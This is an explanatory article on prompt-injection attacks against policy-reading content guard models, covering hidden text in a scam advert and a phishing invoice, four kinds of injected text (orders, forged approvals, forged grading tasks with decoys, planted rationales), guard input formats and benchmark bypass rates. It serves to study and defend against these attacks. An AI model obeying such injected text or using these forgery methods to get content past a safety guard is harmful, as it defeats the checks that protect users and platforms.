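# Injected instructions and fake policy text aimed at reasoning-based content guard models

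## What a policy-reading guard model is and how content can address it

A guard model judges whether a text violates a policy, so that an application can pass or block the text. Developers place guards in front of chat assistants and AI agents, and platforms use them to screen posts and adverts. Because a guard has to read the text it judges, the writer of a scam or a dangerous request can include a few lines meant for the guard itself. Security researchers call the general technique prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that a language model is supposed to treat as data.

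Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a case that the team first made public in December 2025. A scam web page advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount, with fabricated reader comments underneath. The page's code also contained text hidden from shoppers and written for an AI system that reviews adverts. Some of this text posed as new instructions for the reviewer, some as a notice that a compliance team had already validated the advert, and some as a structured record of a review that ended in approval. Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on one page, using text at font size zero, text placed off the screen, the same command in several languages, and text that a script decoded only after the page loaded.

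Nobody has shown that any of it worked. Unit 42 uses the word "bypass" in its heading, but states in the body that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed ad-checking agent. Some secondary accounts have since reported the attempt as a success. SoftwareSeni's *IPI in the Wild*, for example, says the page manipulated a review agent into approving the advert. It also misreports Unit 42's finding that 75.8% of pages held a single injected prompt, claiming that those pages had no other content, so Unit 42's original report is the safer source.

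It is also hard to say how common such attempts are. Unit 42 puts the share of its detected injections that were meant to evade AI content moderation at 9.5% in its text and 5.5% in its chart. Neither figure is a rate for web pages or adverts in general. At least one other attempt has been documented. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* relays the security company StrongestLayer's account of a fake Booking.com invoice, sent in September 2025, whose hidden text told any language model to classify the email as benign and supplied a ready-made description of it as a routine business notice.

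### Kinds of guard

An encoder classifier maps a text directly to label scores and generates no text. One example is LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter model from *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026). It processes the whole input in a single pass and predicts three fixed labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response complied or refused. Its input does not include the policy. To train a traditional classifier, people label thousands of examples under a written policy, and the classifier infers the boundary from those labels without being given the policy itself (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). Changing the policy therefore requires retraining the classifier.

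A generative guard is built on a text-generating language model and writes its verdict, often as a single word. Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern with a prompt that contains a fixed list of hazard categories and the conversation to grade.

A policy-as-prompt guard receives its policy as text at run time instead of learning a fixed rule set in training. The name comes from *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), in which Palla, Redondo García and colleagues describe the shift from training models on annotated data to putting the guidelines in the prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) formalizes the task as estimating Pr(y = 1 | q), where y = 1 means a violation and q is a single input that combines a task instruction, the policy and the content. The application then compares that probability with a threshold. The content slot is the part of q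 that holds the untrusted text.

Policy-reading guard models are practical because a moderation team can change the rules by editing a sentence. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this advantage in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, but conclude that a written policy cannot by itself guarantee how the model behaves, partly because of prompt injection.

A reasoning guard first generates a chain of reasoning r from the input x, then a verdict y from both x and r. In Na's notation, P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) · P(y | x, r). An attacker's text is part of x, so it can influence the verdict directly or through the reasoning.

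Much of the evidence on attacks comes from guards that have only some of these properties. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) benchmarked five guards, of which only gpt-oss-safeguard reasons in writing. Another of the five, Shieldstral, takes a developer's policy and answers a yes-or-no question without any reasoning. Jev, a commercial judge from TypeSafe AI, does not fit the usual classes well. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model for which the developer writes the questions, but which generates no text and returns only a probability for each permitted answer.

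| Guard | What it returns | Where the policy comes from | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | Label scores | Labels seen in training | No |
| Llama Guard 3 | A short text verdict | A fixed category list in the prompt | No |
| Shieldstral | Yes or no | The developer, at run time | No |
| Jev | Probabilities for preset answers | The developer's questions, at run time | No |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | A text verdict in a format the developer sets | The developer, at run time | Yes |

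### One post through gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October 2025 as a research preview, in two sizes, 120b and 20b. Both are fine-tuned versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models, and anyone may download and modify them. They follow the approach of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement fine-tuning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding it when its judgement matched that of human experts.

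OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* includes a sample spam policy. One harmless post, "How do I upload a product photo?", is enough to show the sequence.

The developer puts the policy in the system message, the part of the input reserved for whoever runs the model. The sample policy defines spam, describes one class of allowed content and three classes of increasingly serious spam, gives short examples of each, and includes an instruction to answer VALID or INVALID. The developer can also set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high in the system message. The application then puts the post to be classified in the user message.

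Next the model writes its reasoning in a channel separate from the answer. For this post, it might write that the text asks for help with a feature, promotes nothing and contains no links. It might add that the policy lists useful requests for information as allowed and that no spam class applies. The model then writes VALID in the output channel. A developer can also ask for rule numbers and a short rationale. The application reads the verdict and publishes the post, though OpenAI leaves that step to the developer, who may use the verdict differently or ignore it.

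This case is easy because the sample policy gives the same question as an example of allowed content. The same weights would grade the same post under a policy on fake product reviews or cheating in video games, with no retraining. The written reasoning also lets a reviewer inspect how the model handled the policy, but OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy in force.

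OpenAI reports classification accuracy of 46.3% for the 120b model and 43.6% for the 20b. The scoring rule explains a good part of why these scores look poor for a labelling job. OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted a test input as correct only if the model's labels matched the reference labels under every policy. If a model labelled correctly under any one policy 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all seven of seven policies right only about 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). OpenAI does not say how many policies it used, so accuracy per policy cannot be calculated from the reported scores.

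The comparison with other models is more informative than the absolute scores. On the same test, gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model, scored 43.2%, the two original gpt-oss models about 32%, and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. On OpenAI's public moderation dataset from 2022, both safeguard models reached an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 combines the share of violations that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On ToxicChat, a set of real user queries to a chatbot, they reached 79.3% and 79.9%. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model is slow and expensive to run on everything. Internally, OpenAI often uses small classifiers to pick out the relevant content and runs Safety Reasoner only on that.

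A guard could score high on any of these tests and still misclassify content written to defeat it. OpenAI separately ran chat-style tests of conflicting instructions, and the safeguard models tended to score below the gpt-oss models they came from.

### What the attacker controls

In Kanwat's threat model, the attacker writes only the content and can't change the policy, the system prompt, the decision threshold or the guard's weights. The content can be a user's message, a passage retrieved by a search tool, the output of a tool in an agent's loop, or an earlier turn of a conversation. It contains a harmful request, which must stay readable because the attacker wants the system behind the guard to receive it intact. The attack succeeds if the guard wrongly judges the content "safe".

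Let G(c) be the guard's score for content c, with higher scores meaning more harmful, and let τ be the threshold at or above which the guard flags content. A flagged item is a harmful item h with G(h) ≥ τ before any attack. The attacker adds injected text p, and the attack succeeds if G(h ⊕ p) < τ, where ⊕ joins the two texts. The bypass rate is the share of flagged items that the guard clears once p is added. It excludes harmful items that the guard misses without p, since they need no attack.

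Kanwat measures only whether an attack gets past the guard. A model behind the guard may still refuse the request, so a cleared item is a failure of one layer, and any harm depends on the rest of the system.

Attackers also differ in what they know. Li and colleagues distinguish an attacker who sees only the final routing decision, one who knows the wording of the guard's questions, and one who buys access to the same guard and searches offline for text that works. They treat the second as the realistic default, because TypeSafe publishes its recommended questions. Attackers can also know the policy wording of some policy-as-prompt guards. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) released safety policies formatted as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, and any attacker can read the policy of a developer who adopts them unchanged.

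A false "safe" verdict is one of several outcomes an attacker might want. Li and colleagues also define three other attacks. The first steers a guard that chooses among several actions towards a particular wrong one. The second weakens the verdict while the guard still reports high confidence, so that no human checks it. The third needs no harmful request, because it pushes harmless traffic into the review queue until reviewers have less attention for anything else.

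### Four kinds of injected text

Injected text is text inside the content slot that someone wrote to influence the guard. It comes in four broad kinds:

- Claims and orders assert that the content is safe, or tell the guard to clear it.
- Forged approvals imitate a decision that someone has already taken, such as a moderator's sign-off or an earlier safety verdict on the same content (a forged verdict).
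- Forged policy or tasks imitate the developer's part of the input, by adding a clause to the policy or by posing a new question about a different text.
- Planted rationales imitate reasoning and end in the conclusion the attacker wants.

These kinds of attack rely on different failures. An order works only if the guard obeys it, and a forged approval works only if the guard gives weight to a decision it cannot check. A forged task works without either failure because it imitates the guard's real job, which is to apply a question or policy to a given text. If the content contains a second grading task that looks complete, the guard may answer that one instead, correctly judging a harmless text that the attacker supplied. Kanwat calls this target rebinding and the harmless text a decoy. Telling a guard to ignore instructions in the content does not help against a forged task that contains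 no instruction. On Shieldstral, Kanwat measured bypass rates ranging from zero for a bare order to 100% for a complete forged task.

The most obvious targets of planted rationales are guards that reason in writing. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) gives reason to take these rationales seriously. In its experiments, language models recognised their own reasoning largely by its style, and fabricated reasoning lost most of its effect when it was rewritten to keep the argument but remove the style. However, those experiments tried to make models comply with requests, whereas a guard judges content against a policy.

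Real-world attacks combine these kinds of text. The advert page used orders, forged approvals and replacement instructions. The phishing email used an order and a description that a guard model could repeat as its own finding if it didn't check the content carefully.

Disguising a harmful request is a separate attack, which Kanwat leaves out of scope. A writer can encode the request, paraphrase it or split it into fragments so that the guard fails to recognise it. Injected text leaves the harm in plain view and targets the guard's judgement instead. The two attacks can occur together. The advert page is a slightly confusing example because it hid the injected text, while the scam advert itself had to stay visible for people to buy the glasses.

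A persuasive reason for a request is harder to separate from the request itself. Li and colleagues added a sentence to harmful requests that asked only why someone might make such a request, for use on a teaching slide. With that addition, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model used as a judge, passed more than half of the requests it had blocked. Li and colleagues rightly say this is not necessarily a mistake, because the added sentence changes what the writer is asking for, and a careful human moderator might change the verdict too. A note that claims prior approval doesn't change the request, and a real approval would reach the guard through the application rather than in the text under review.

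The border is still not always clear. A writer who says that a request is for licensed research is describing the request, but the guard cannot verify the claim, and under some policies the purpose decides whether there is a violation. Some lines addressed to a machine are also not attacks. Unit 42's article, for example, opens by asking AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. Anyone testing a guard therefore has to determine first what verdict the policy requires for the whole text, including the addition, and should count a bypass only if that verdict is still a violation.

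## Tracing where policy and content meet in the guard's input

A test of a guard should start from the exact text the model receives, which application code tends to hide. A developer passes a policy and a post to a library, which adds labels, role markers and sometimes closing instructions. Printing the finished input and marking who wrote each part shows which words an attacker can supply and which the guard has to follow.

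One invented post illustrates all the formats below. A user of a marketplace forum writes, "I reported this seller, and the moderator replied that the listing does not violate the spam policy. Is it safe to buy?" The post is harmless and addresses other shoppers, but it looks a lot like the text that a guard's maker and developer put around it, because it quotes a verdict, names a policy and ends with a question about safety.

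### Three inputs, part by part

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats moderation as an instruction-following task. The input has four parts: a numbered list of violation categories, a statement of whose messages to grade, the conversation, and the required output format. The Llama Guard 4 template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* starts with the task and the category list, then gives the conversation, and ends with an instruction to assess only the last turn of the chosen speaker. Meta wrote the opening and closing lines and the 14 default categories. Developers may rewrite the categories, and outsiders write the user turns.

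The forum post would be a user turn in that conversation. To check the assistant's answer, the developer has to include both the post and the answer. If the answer repeats part of the post, an outsider's words also appear in the assistant turn.

Meta states that the tags around the category list and the conversation are ordinary text, not special tokens (reserved vocabulary items that a chat format uses as markers). Any user can type them. The whole prompt, including the category list, also sits inside a single user turn of the underlying chat format, so there is no role boundary (the markers that separate system, developer, user and tool text) between the categories and the post.

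Mistral's guard has a role boundary, but it doesn't separate the developer's policy from the content being checked. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a fixed system message that explains the format, followed by a user message with three labelled fields: instruction, query and document. The developer writes the instruction, which sets how strict to be, and the query, which is a single yes-or-no question. The document holds the content, here an outsider's forum post. Only plain-text labels separate the developer's text from the outsider's within the user message.

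The application reads Shieldstral's raw scores for "yes" and "no", z_yes and z_no, and computes

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

By default it flags the post when s reaches 0.5. Everything in the input, from whatever writer, has to act through those two numbers.

As in the earlier spam example, gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy in the system message and the post in the user message. According to OpenAI's user guide, serving software such as vLLM applies the harmony format, which wraps each message in role markers. Of the three designs, only this one uses a role boundary to separate policy from content.

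A developer can lose this separation by accident, because the policy template in the same guide ends with a placeholder for the content and a request for the answer. Replacing the placeholder with the forum post puts the post in the system message, next to the rules. The guide also recommends including four to six short labelled examples, so a normal policy already contains snippets that look like posts, each with a verdict attached.

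| Guard | Where the policy sits | Where the content sits | What separates them | What follows the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Category list in the user turn | Conversation in the same turn | Plain-text tags | Closing instructions from the model's maker |
| Shieldstral | Instruction and query fields in the user message | Document field in the same message | Plain-text labels | Only the chat format's own markers |
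| gpt-oss-safeguard | System message | User message | A role boundary | Only the chat format's own markers |

### One sequence of tokens

The model receives the boundary between roles as a few more tokens in its input. The tokenizer turns the finished input into one list, and the model looks up a starting vector for each token in a single table, so the word "safe" gets the same starting vector whether OpenAI, a developer or a scammer wrote it.

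The layers above then mix the positions. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split the attention step into two sums. At the position c where the model forms its decision, the update is

h_c = Σ_{j∈T} α_cj W h_j + Σ_{j∈U} α_cj W h_j.

T is the set of trusted positions, such as the policy, and U is the set of untrusted positions, such as the forum post. The weight α_cj measures how much position c draws on position j, and W is a learned matrix. Both sums go into the same vector, which the guard uses to produce its verdict. Setting every weight on U to zero would stop attackers from influencing the verdict, but the guard could no longer read the post.

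Position and role markers give the model clues about who wrote what. Whether it uses them depends on its training, which researchers can check with role probes that estimate the role a model assigns to each token. Attackers can forge plain-text labels, but Pant and colleagues' claim that they can forge the markers is too broad for special tokens. Kanwat tokenized content separately with special-token parsing switched off, so a marker typed by an attacker became ordinary text. An attacker can still imitate the marker's appearance, and Kanwat's forged tasks led gpt-oss-safeguard to clear most of the items it had flagged, despite its role boundary.

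### Text to obey and text to judge

A policy-as-prompt guard can't follow the usual advice against prompt injection, which is to treat all input as data, because its input includes the policy it must obey. Its developers train it to reverse a verdict when a few words of that policy change.

Inan and colleagues trained their model on edited copies of their training examples. In some copies, they deleted the categories that a harmful example violated and changed its label to "safe", which taught the model to consider only the categories listed in its input. The Shieldstral team paired the same passage with two different queries. For instance, a passage about setting fire to a house with people asleep inside gets "yes" for a query about physical violence and "no" for one about a related category that the passage doesn't fit.

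This makes the guards adaptable, but it also rewards them for letting a short piece of text change their verdict on the same content. That is fine as long as the text comes from the developer. Kanwat points out that the Llama Guard paper warns of possible prompt injection, while the Shieldstral paper reports no test of it.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) defines a score for how well a model separates instructions from data. The score compares the model's behaviour when the same probe text appears where the model should carry it out and where it should only process it. A model that simply joined its instructions and data into one input would score poorly.

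A guard developer could adapt the idea with a harmless policy clause, such as one that exempts second-hand books from the spam rules. The clause should change the verdict on an advert for used books if the developer adds it to the policy, but not if it appears in the advert itself. The published score concerns language models in general, so a low value would not indicate how often a particular guard gives a wrong verdict.

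Ordinary content is full of text that looks like instructions, so deleting or flagging all such text would be simpler but would also catch legitimate content. A guard in front of a chatbot checks user messages, which are usually commands. OpenAI's sample spam policy has a separate label for requests to write spam. Its sample policy on dangerous activities for teenagers allows news reports, safety warnings and refusals that discuss the banned activity by name. People who appeal a moderation decision will tend to quote the rule and the verdict against them, as the forum user did.

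Labels are just as common. Shieldstral turned prompts and responses into training documents using formats picked at random from seven families, including bracketed, XML-style and markdown labels. This was a sensible way to prepare the guard for real transcripts, but it also taught the model that documents often contain their own labels. Nobody has tested whether that training made forged labels more effective.

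Kanwat generated harmless test texts from nine templates, including FAQs, forms, chat logs and JSON records. A simple filter that looked for label-like strings flagged more than half of the texts. The guard has to treat such structure as part of the post, which is harder than detecting it.

### OpenAI's tests of conflicting instructions

OpenAI tried to teach gpt-oss-safeguard an instruction hierarchy, in which the system message takes priority over the developer message and the developer message over the user message. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the technical report that gave the accuracy scores above, describes how OpenAI collected examples in which messages in different roles conflicted and trained the models to follow this order.

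In the prompt-injection hijacking test, a system message forbids the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition holds, and a user message is designed to make the model say it. Higher scores are better, and both guards scored lower than the gpt-oss models that OpenAI tuned them from. The 20b guard scored 0.512, against 0.639 for its original model, and the 120b guard scored 0.728, against 0.780.

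Further tests checked whether a user could extract the system prompt, get a password the model had been told to keep secret, or trick the model into saying a forbidden phrase.

| Test (higher is better) | gpt-oss-120b | 120b guard | gpt-oss-20b | 20b guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection hijacking | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| System prompt extraction | 0.832 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.867 |
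| Phrase protection, rule in system message | 0.912 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.642 |
| Phrase protection, rule in developer message | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
| Password protection, rule in system message | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.930 |
| Password protection, rule in developer message | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.921 |

(For the phrase and password tests, OpenAI's own table prints the 120b guard's name over the last column as well, evidently by mistake.)

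The guards scored lower in ten of the twelve comparisons. On the extraction and password tests, where the model has to keep a secret, no score fell by more than 2.5 points, and the 120b guard gained 16 points on extraction. The large losses were all on tests where the model must not say a particular phrase. The 20b guard lost 22 points when the rule against the phrase was in the developer message.

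OpenAI has no explanation for the drop and says more research is needed. It also says these tests used the models in chat, which is not their intended use. None of the tests had the model grade a post against a policy, so 0.512 does not mean that half of all injected posts would get through.

Still, the phrase tests partly resemble an attack on a guard, where the attacker also wants the model to produce one specific short output. That is a reason to run the same comparison on a classification task. OpenAI treats the hierarchy as less important for these models because it doesn't recommend them for direct use by the public. This argument is weak for a content guard, which may never chat with end users but reads their text on every call.

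The printed input also shows which role the policy ended up in. This is worth checking because serving software applies the harmony format automatically, and the 20b guard protected a phrase better when the rule was in the system message (0.642) than in the developer message (0.439).

Even a guard that followed the hierarchy perfectly would not be fully protected, because the hierarchy resolves conflicts between instructions, and forged approvals and forged grading tasks need not contain instructions.

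### Arguments over policies written as prompts

Despite these weaknesses, putting the policy in the same input as the content avoids some problems that *Policy-as-Prompt* describes with training a classifier on labelled examples. Annotators disagree, and when the guidelines change, relabelling the old examples is often impractical, so a classifier can end up learning from a mixture of old and new rules. With the guidelines in the prompt, a platform can respond to a new kind of abuse as soon as someone has written and tested the new wording.

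*Policy-as-Prompt* acknowledges that replacing a large set of labels with a prompt removes redundancy. One annotator's misreading has little effect on the result when there are many labels, but one badly phrased sentence in a prompt can affect every verdict. The paper cites studies in which models performed differently when their instructions came as bullet points instead of paragraphs, or when only capitalization and spacing changed. Those studies involved no attacker, but if a developer's formatting can change the results by accident, text that deliberately imitates a policy could plausibly change them too.

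Neumann and colleagues go further in their July 2026 critique. Their technical argument is that a moderation prompt is one layer in what they call a prompt stack, where the model maker's instructions outrank the developer's, and the developer's outrank the end user's. A platform may believe it has written a hard rule when it has added one more instruction to a stack it only partly controls.

The rest of the critique is about people, and it would apply even if somebody solved prompt injection. Moderators discuss hard cases, hear appeals and adjust the rules as a community changes. When a model applies the rules instead, moderators get less practice judging cases and lose some of the knowledge they need to write better rules. Communities may also start to phrase their rules to suit the model. A model can't take responsibility for a wrong decision, so Neumann and colleagues want AI only to assist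 human decisions or supplement human deliberation.

The paper by Neumann and colleagues reports no experiments, and its warning about prompt injection rests on earlier work. It is most convincing on accountability, which benchmark scores can't settle. The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since *Policy-as-Prompt* describes current systems as hybrids that human moderators oversee and calls for research before anyone gives the models more autonomy. They differ on how much better prompts and testing can achieve. *Policy-as-Prompt* recommends ways to make the method work, whereas Neumann and colleagues argue that even a well-tested prompt gives a community no guarantee about how it will be governed.

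### What the inseparability theorem proves

Pant and colleagues try to turn the missing guarantee into a theorem. They call the property they want Semantic-Faithful Control. Let s be the trusted text, u the untrusted text and Y(s‖u) the model's probabilities over its possible actions when it reads s followed by u. Let Π keep only the actions that control something, such as refusing a request or authorizing a tool. The property is

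u ≡ u′ ⇒ Π Y(s‖u) = Π Y(s‖u′),

where u ≡ u′ means that the two texts have the same meaning for the task. Applied to a guard, s is the policy with its template, u is the content and the controlled action is the verdict. Two posts that mean the same must then get the same verdict under the same policy, however their authors wrote them.

The theorem covers models that process trusted and untrusted text in the same internal computation, have nothing outside the attacker's reach that enforces the separation between them, and compute their decision from the shared result. Llama Guard, Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard appear to meet all three conditions.

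The proof begins with the question of who wrote what. Suppose an ideal observer sees one internal vector and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with equal odds beforehand. Its error rate is

P = ½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of text never produce the same vectors and 0 if they produce them equally often. With a TV of 0.9, the observer is wrong 5% of the time. Overlap is certain at the input, because both kinds of text use the same words. In a comparison of collected system prompts with user messages, Pant and colleagues found that 61.5% to 82.3% of the tokens in the system prompts also occurred in the user messages, depending on the tokenizer.

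They have to assume that the two kinds of text overlap deeper in the model. They measured the distance between them inside Llama 3.1 8B using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic for how far apart two distributions lie. The distance rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. They read this as partial separation that fades, but a middling value does not prove that the distributions overlap.

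The next step uses the attention sum given earlier to show that untrusted text reaches the decision. The last step is that training covers only a finite number of the endless ways to write the same thing, so good behaviour on the training examples can't prove that the verdict on a new wording will be correct. The theorem's conclusion is that no mechanism inside the shared computation can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control for all inputs.

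The argument shows only that training cannot guarantee a correct verdict. According to the abstract, perfect prevention is impossible, but the final lines of the proof move from "training does not certify this verdict" to "this verdict is wrong", which does not follow. A guard that calls everything unsafe would be useless, but it satisfies the equation because it treats every rewording alike. The argument about finite training also has little to do with mixing instructions and data, since it applies to any model that learns from examples, including an encoder classifier that never sees a policy.

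Pant and colleagues also ran a small behavioural test of five injection techniques on two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Both models refused the harmful request every time. The injected text changed the length and wording of some replies, which the researchers say is not a direct violation of the property. For actual violations, they rely on earlier work in which apparently meaningless strings made chat models comply with requests they had refused.

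Which attacks on a guard the theorem covers depends on what counts as "the same meaning". The paper's cautious version covers changes of encoding and the addition of meaningless strings. It leaves out a fake note from a moderator, because the note has meaning. A tester can instead define two texts as equivalent whenever the policy requires the same verdict for both, in which case the theorem also covers forged approvals and decoys. The theorem still gives no failure rate. It is consistent with a guard that fails once in a million attacks or every time, so it cannot replace measurement.

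The theorem does not cover some designs. A developer could process policy and content in separate encoders with a narrow, controlled connection, or block attention from untrusted positions into the parts of the model that produce the verdict. Pant and colleagues also mention *ASIDE* (2025), which applies a fixed rotation to the vectors of data tokens so that the same word has different initial vectors as data and as an instruction.

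The remaining exception is an external policy engine that makes the decision outside the model. A guard that reads its policy and the content in one sequence does not qualify, even if it is separate from the assistant it protects, because it meets the theorem's three conditions itself. Adding it leaves a second model with the same lack of guarantee. A rule in ordinary code, such as a fixed limit on which tools an agent may call, avoids this problem if it ignores the wording of the content.

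## Measuring how often injected text changes a verdict

A tester can measure how often injected text works by running the same harmful items through the guard twice, once alone and once with the injected text added. The steps go in this order:

1. Fix the guard's version, policy, input format and threshold.
2. Run every harmful item through the guard with no attack, along with a set of harmless items.
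3. Keep the harmful items that the guard flags.
4. Add the injected text to each flagged item, leave the item itself unchanged, and run it again.
5. Count the items that the guard now clears, divide by the number of flagged items, and attach a confidence interval.

The result is the bypass rate, b. The clean runs also give the clean miss rate, m, which is the share of all harmful items that the guard passes when there is no attack, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that it flags. The false-positive rate matters because a guard that flags everything would have no misses and be impossible to bypass, but would be unusable.

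The labels on the test items need checking first. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier chatbot study. Of the ten about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were fine. In a guard test, items like these would inflate the clean miss rate, since passing them may be the correct verdict.

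Failed calls can also distort the count. Li and colleagues translated harmful requests into Chinese to see whether judges would miss them. In the first run, the translating model silently refused 43% of the requests, which produced a large gap between Jev (8% passed) and the language-model judges (23 to 38%). The gap disappeared once every request had a translation. Studies also need a rule for counting malformed replies from the guard. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured how often rewording a policy changed a judge's verdict. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate above its normal variation was 7.6% if they left out malformed replies and 26.6% if they counted each one as a changed verdict.

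### How GuardRebind works

Kanwat's benchmark, GuardRebind, applies this procedure to five guards. Its texts come from six public datasets of harmful requests, labelled conversations and moderation examples (AdvBench, HarmBench, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails, OpenAI's moderation test set and ToxicChat). Two more datasets, XSTest and OR-Bench, add harmless texts that guards tend to flag by mistake. The benchmark has 20,000 harmful and 20,000 harmless items. A hash of each item's normalized text determines whether it goes into the training, development or test set, so exact duplicates are always in the same set.

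The main test uses 600 harmful and 600 harmless items per guard. For gpt-oss-safeguard, which Kanwat reached through a paid API, it uses 200 of each. The clean runs already show how different the guards are:

| Guard | Kind of model | Flagged items | Clean miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | Generative guard, policy at run time | 300 of 600 | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Generative guard, fixed categories | 374 of 600 | 37.7% | 15.8% |
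| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | Generative guard, fixed categories | 168 of 600 | 72.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B (Alibaba) | Generative guard, fixed categories | 536 of 600 | 10.7% | 27.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Reasoning guard, policy at run time | 113 of 200 | 43.5% | 12.0% |

The first four guards return a score, and Kanwat counts 0.5 or more as a flag. Qwen3Guard also has a "controversial" label, which its score adds to "unsafe". This helps explain both its low miss rate and its many false alarms. Kanwat takes only the verdict from gpt-oss-safeguard.

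The attacks come from a grammar, which is a list of choices such as how many grading tasks to forge, where to put them and how harmful to make the decoy. Each combination of choices is an attack family. Kanwat ran 52 families and 5 controls on every guard, with three versions of each family per item so that no result depends on a single decoy sentence.

Kanwat also wrote down predictions before the runs, in two protocols. One covers a first study of Shieldstral on 75 flagged AdvBench requests, and the other covers the benchmark and the later work on defences. The paper lists the predictions that failed, which makes the rest easier to believe. Kanwat had expected, for example, that escaping the label characters in the content would stop the attack, but the attack still cleared about nine in ten flagged items. The paper also records four departures from the second protocol, the last made after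 a first round of test results on the defended guards. It names no outside registry, so readers have to trust Kanwat's account of when each prediction was fixed.

### Why a lower bypass rate can be the larger loss

To find the share of all harmful items that pass under attack, add the items that the guard misses anyway to the ones that the attack clears:

share passed = m + (1 − m) × b.

Without an attack, ShieldGemma flags 168 of 600 harmful items, so the share it misses is m = 432/600 = 0.72. The strongest attack family against it gets all 168 flagged items past the guard, which raises the share passed to 0.72 + 0.28 × 1 = 1. Qwen3Guard flags 536 of 600, so m = 0.107. The strongest family against it gets 93.4% of the flagged items through, so the share passed is 0.107 + 0.893 × 0.934 = 0.941.

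ShieldGemma had the higher bypass rate, but the attack removed far more of Qwen3Guard's detections. Qwen3Guard fell from 536 detections to about 35, a loss of roughly 500, while ShieldGemma lost 168. The second term of the formula, (1 − m) × b, measures this loss, which is 83 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 28 for ShieldGemma.

The formula assumes that items missed without the attack stay missed with it, but odd additions can make a guard stricter. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) put fixed sentences before or after unchanged chatbot replies. When they added a disclaimer to harmful replies, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged ten that it had missed without the disclaimer and cleared none that it had flagged. The formula can therefore slightly overstate the total for a fixed attack, although an attacker can always leave the addition out.

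Both m and b also depend on the mix of items. GuardRebind's six datasets are not a sample of any deployed guard's traffic, so 94.1% doesn't estimate the rate in deployment. The mix affects comparisons between guards too, since the 168 items ShieldGemma flags may be the most blatant ones. A fairer comparison uses only the items that both guards flag. Kanwat does this when comparing trained versions of Shieldstral, but not across the five guards.

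### Controls

A bypass shows that the verdict changed, but not why. Injected text makes the input longer, moves the harmful request away from the end and adds harmless words. Any of these could change the verdict even if the text's claims had no effect on the guard.

Replacing the injected text with neutral filler of the same length tests for the effect of length and position. On Shieldstral, filler after the request cleared none of the 75 flagged items. On Llama Guard 3 1B, harmless text with no forged structure cleared 41.2%, so much of any bypass rate on that guard comes from having any text after the request. The forgery that works on Qwen3Guard is about 1,350 characters long, compared with 110 to 210 for the other guards. Filler of matching length cleared only 4.7% of Qwen3Guard's flagged items, so length is not the main cause of the bypass.

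Another control keeps the words of the attack but removes the labels that make them look like a grading task. On Shieldstral, the unlabeled version got no items cleared, while every label style Kanwat tried worked on most items.

Harmful decoys test for target rebinding, in which the guard grades the decoy instead of the request. If rebinding is happening, the guard should flag a harmful decoy and the attack should fail. If the guard is just confused, the decoy's content should make little difference. Under one forgery, ShieldGemma cleared about 84% of the items it had flagged, whether or not the decoy was harmful, so rebinding is a poor explanation for that result.

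This control only works if the guard rates the decoy as harmful. Kanwat's pre-registered "harmful" decoy scored just 0.03 out of 1 when Shieldstral graded it alone. Kanwat declared that test invalid and ran an exploratory one with a decoy that scored close to 1. The new decoy stopped the attack on all 39 items. Scoring every decoy alone before the main run would have caught the problem.

### Verdicts that change without an attack

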